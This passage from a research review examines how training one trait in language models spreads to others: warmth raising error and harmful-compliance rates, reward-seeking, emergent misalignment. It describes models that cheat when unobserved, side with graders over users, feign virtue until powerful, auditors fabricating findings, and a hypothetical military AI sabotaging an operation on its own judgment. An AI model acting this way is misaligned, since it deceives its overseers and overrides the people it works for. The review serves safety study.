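Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the core results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, using their own data, but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their data were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

### Can a rigid rule teach self-protection?

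Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants the model to have. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rigid rules, partly because of what a rule might teach the model. The constitution's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. If the model follows this rule even when it doesn't serve the person, it may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. It could then behave that way in other situations.

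The argument is that someone who applies an unhelpful rule is probably protecting themselves, and that self-protective people treat others worse in general. The constitution presents this as a risk rather than an experimental finding.

Human studies give the first step little support. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiments, people who followed a pointless rule tended to give slightly more money to strangers, so following rules does not by itself imply selfishness. The constitution's case is narrower, because following its rule works against another person's interests. The closest human example is the French quiz-show study, where agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks when the host told them to. That looks more like deference than self-protection, though the study did not measure self-protection.

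A counselor might make an unhelpful referral to avoid blame, because they trust the rule, or because their employer insists on it. If the training prompt states the rule, following it mainly shows obedience, much as inoculation prompting makes bad code look like a response to a request. If the prompt doesn't mention the rule, the referral looks more like the character's own choice. The constitution's worry is therefore more plausible for rules that appear only in the developer's scoring.

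Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about keeping a model's instructions secret. Training the model to say that it doesn't know them could make it more willing to lie in general, so they prefer that it say it can't disclose them. The inference is more direct here because claiming not to know the instructions is a lie, whereas a needless referral is only a possible sign of self-protection.

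We also lack direct evidence from models that teaching them rules makes them selfish. In Hunter and colleagues' analysis, rule-based ethics and caring about the user belonged to different factors, so there is no sign of a strong link between them, positive or negative. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kutasov and colleagues in which documents explaining why an AI should behave well worked better than examples of good behavior alone. This is a reason to teach explanations, but it doesn't show that rules cause selfishness.

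Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of a model to make the same needless referrals, stating the rule in the prompt for only one of them. If the constitution is right, the copy trained without the stated rule should become more self-protective on unrelated tasks, such as admitting its mistakes. A third copy, trained to make referrals only when they help, would show how much of the change comes from training of any kind.

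Rules also have advantages that a model's character can't easily provide. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a well-meaning military AI that sabotages an operation because it reasonably believes the operation is unjust. The government then replaces it with a model that simply obeys. A model with clear, publicly tested rules about military work would have been more predictable, and might not have been replaced. The constitution itself includes a few absolute rules for very dangerous cases.

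### Warm models make more mistakes

Training a model to have a desirable trait, such as warmth, can also make it less reliable. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's answers in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on these conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

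The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on all four kinds of question. The next table shows how the difference depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question, with deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, with a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
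| The question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply lost knowledge. Fine-tuning in general was not the cause either. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold style, the change in errors ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. Telling a model to be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but a weaker and less consistent one.

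Human correlations would not have predicted this link between warmth and unreliability. Agreeable people tend to be slightly more conscientious, and they are no more likely to lie for money. If we treat factual reliability as part of conscientiousness, the link is invented. But Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a closer human parallel in how people tell white lies and soften hard truths to protect relationships. The verdict on that comparison is "unknown" because we have no measured correlation between warmth and white lies.

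Whether warmth also weakens safety depends on the model and the test. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned four small models on similarly rewritten data, and two of them became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, an existing collection of empathetic conversations, had a worse effect.

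Cheung and Yang tried to keep models warm without making them compliant. They suspected that models learn the two traits together because users in ordinary warm conversations are pleasant, so the assistant never has to be kind and firm at once. They tried to fix this by making the user disagreeable (skeptical, blunt and resistant to pressure) without making the assistant less agreeable. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests in their first experiment, which used existing conversations.

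| Model | Before training | After EmpatheticDialogues | After conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 75% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 37% | 59% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 90% | 51% |

In a second experiment, Cheung and Yang rewrote one set of conversations in several ways. Making only the users disagreeable recovered much of the safety but made most models little or no warmer. When they also made the assistant's replies warm and calming, the models became both warmer and safer than before training. However, the difference in compliance compared with ordinary warmth training was statistically clear in only one of the four models after correction for multiple comparisons. On a broader set of attacks, it was clear in two.

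The scoring may exaggerate the benefit. It counted an answer as harmful unless it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as an apology, and an assistant trained to be gentle may apologise more often. In one example, the supposedly safer model responded to a request about torture by apologising, saying it was unsure what the user meant, and offering to help if the user explained, rather than firmly refusing.

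Cheung and Yang's explanation also lacks strong support from measurements inside the models. They measured how closely the directions for warmth and compliance aligned, with 0 meaning no alignment. In Llama, where their method helped most, the figure was .029 after ordinary warmth training and .026 after their method. Such a small difference can't easily explain a large change in behavior.

### Separating linked traits by training

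Besides changing the conversations, another proposal for avoiding an unwanted link is to train the model to resist it. A developer first fine-tunes a removable adapter on a narrow fault, such as giving bad medical advice. The developer then freezes the adapter and trains the underlying model to answer unrelated questions as the original model would, with and without the adapter. Repeating this with new adapters should teach the model to behave normally in other areas even when someone trains it to have the fault.

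In a small proof of concept, five rounds of this training on Qwen2.5-7B roughly halved emergent misalignment.

| Later training data | Broad misalignment without the treatment | With the treatment | Bad advice on the trained subject, without and with the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26% | 11% | 56% and 46% |
| Risky financial advice | 51% | 26% | 90% and 92% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 22% | 9% | 90% and 91% |

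The treatment used only medical adapters, but it also limited the spread from financial and sports advice. The models still learned to give bad advice, so the treatment weakened the link without making them immune to harmful training. Nobody has checked whether it weakens links that developers want, such as the spread of honesty from medicine to code.

A related experiment reversed the method to create a link between traits. Researchers trained a model to say it loves owls only when it has become misaligned. After they fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, the model named owls as its favorite animal about 92% of the time. This pairing has no basis in human psychology or in stories, so trait links in a model can come entirely from training.

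### Will character still matter in far more capable models?

Critics doubt that a human-like character can guide a system far more capable than any human. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for today's models. But the training text contains no real examples of a superintelligence, so a model that becomes one has to extrapolate from the characters it knows to choices involving concepts they never had. Humans might also revise their values if they became much more intelligent, but the essay argues that they would arrive at different values from the model's, because the model would change through a different process, being rewarded for solving programming and mathematics problems.

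Several readers challenge this in the comments. One points out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either, so a fair comparison has to specify how they would do it. Another expects no sudden break at superintelligence, because the motives that training has strengthened would mostly persist. This reader sees a greater danger in a model that only pretends to be virtuous until it has enough power. A third suggests the more modest goal of building trustworthy AI safety researchers of roughly human ability and having them work on the harder problem.

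These replies make a gradual transition plausible, but they don't show that a character would remain stable through much longer reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues are also uncertain. They expect more reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona, but they did not notice their account becoming less useful when developers greatly expanded such training in 2025.

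The Center on Long-Term Risk lists another way the approach could fail. Some tendencies, such as acquiring resources, may help with almost any goal. If enough training always produces them, choosing a better character won't prevent them. The group still considers personas worth studying, because the first very powerful systems may resemble today's models.

Another objection, which MacAskill and Davidson consider, is that competition will force companies to build whatever character customers want, and that users will override the rest. They reply that companies with quite different models already succeed. Market pressure is also weak in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, where the model's character could matter most.

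### When reward creates the links

Reinforcement learning could link behaviors because they all earn reward. The clearest example is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking, since a model can do either without the other. A reward-seeking model might decide not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice. It would look honest, but it might cheat if it thought nobody was checking.

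Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out rare.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than a useful habit for each task. Each training step multiplies the odds of any strategy that earns reward by 1.05, and there are 200 steps spread evenly over N tasks. A habit gains only from the steps on its own task, while reward-seeking gains from all of them. After training, the odds of reward-seeking against a habit are

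(1 / 1,000) × 1.05^(200 × (1 − 1/N)).

With one task, reward-seeking is still 1,000 times rarer. With two tasks the odds are .13, with four they are 1.5, and with ten they are 6.5. But honesty would benefit in the same way if it earned reward equally well on every task, so the variety of tasks alone doesn't determine which general strategy prevails. That also depends a lot on how common each strategy is at the start and how often it earns reward.

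There is some evidence that this happens in real models. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking, which may depend on the model or the training.

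This makes the OpenAI results harder to interpret, because beneficial-trait training also uses a grader. A model would improve on many of the tests whether it had become more honest or only better at predicting what graders reward. The gains on data from real use make it less likely that better prediction explains all of the improvement, but graders scored those answers too.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that researchers need terms that better match how training works. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and training can make it more or less influential. Kindness could be such a pattern, and so could checking what a grader wants. Researchers can use this term without assuming that a model's patterns form a human-like character.

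### What developers should measure

After training a trait, developers should test a wide range of other traits separately and report the declines as well as the average. OpenAI's model gained 9.1 points on average but got clearly worse on three tests. Developers also need a comparison model with the same amount of training but a different reward, because almost any further training changes a chat model. Repeating the whole run would show how much the results vary by chance.

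Developers should test a trait in conditions where it is likely to fail, including with upset users, mistaken users, users who apply pressure, and prompts that resemble the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues would have underestimated the harm of warmth training if they had asked only plain questions, and standard knowledge tests barely detected it. Developers should also measure what the model does as well as how it describes itself, since some harmful models describe themselves as aligned. To check for reward-seeking, they can vary what the model believes its grader wants and see whether its behavior changes to match.

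If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of cases, developers need about 3 / p independent tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, that means about 30,000 tests.

Other AI models can carry out many of these tests, but they have their own faults. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate others for hidden behaviors. When they scored each investigation on its own, the model learned to manufacture alarming results or state conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, and including harmless models kept false alarms rare. They also cite a 2026 benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models trained to resist detection.

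Human correlations can help developers decide which pairs of traits to test first, but they can't replace the tests. In Hunter and colleagues' study, human correlations predicted spillover much less accurately than results from the same training in other models did. They also can't predict one-way effects, where training one trait changes another but not the reverse. For warmth, they would have pointed in the wrong direction.
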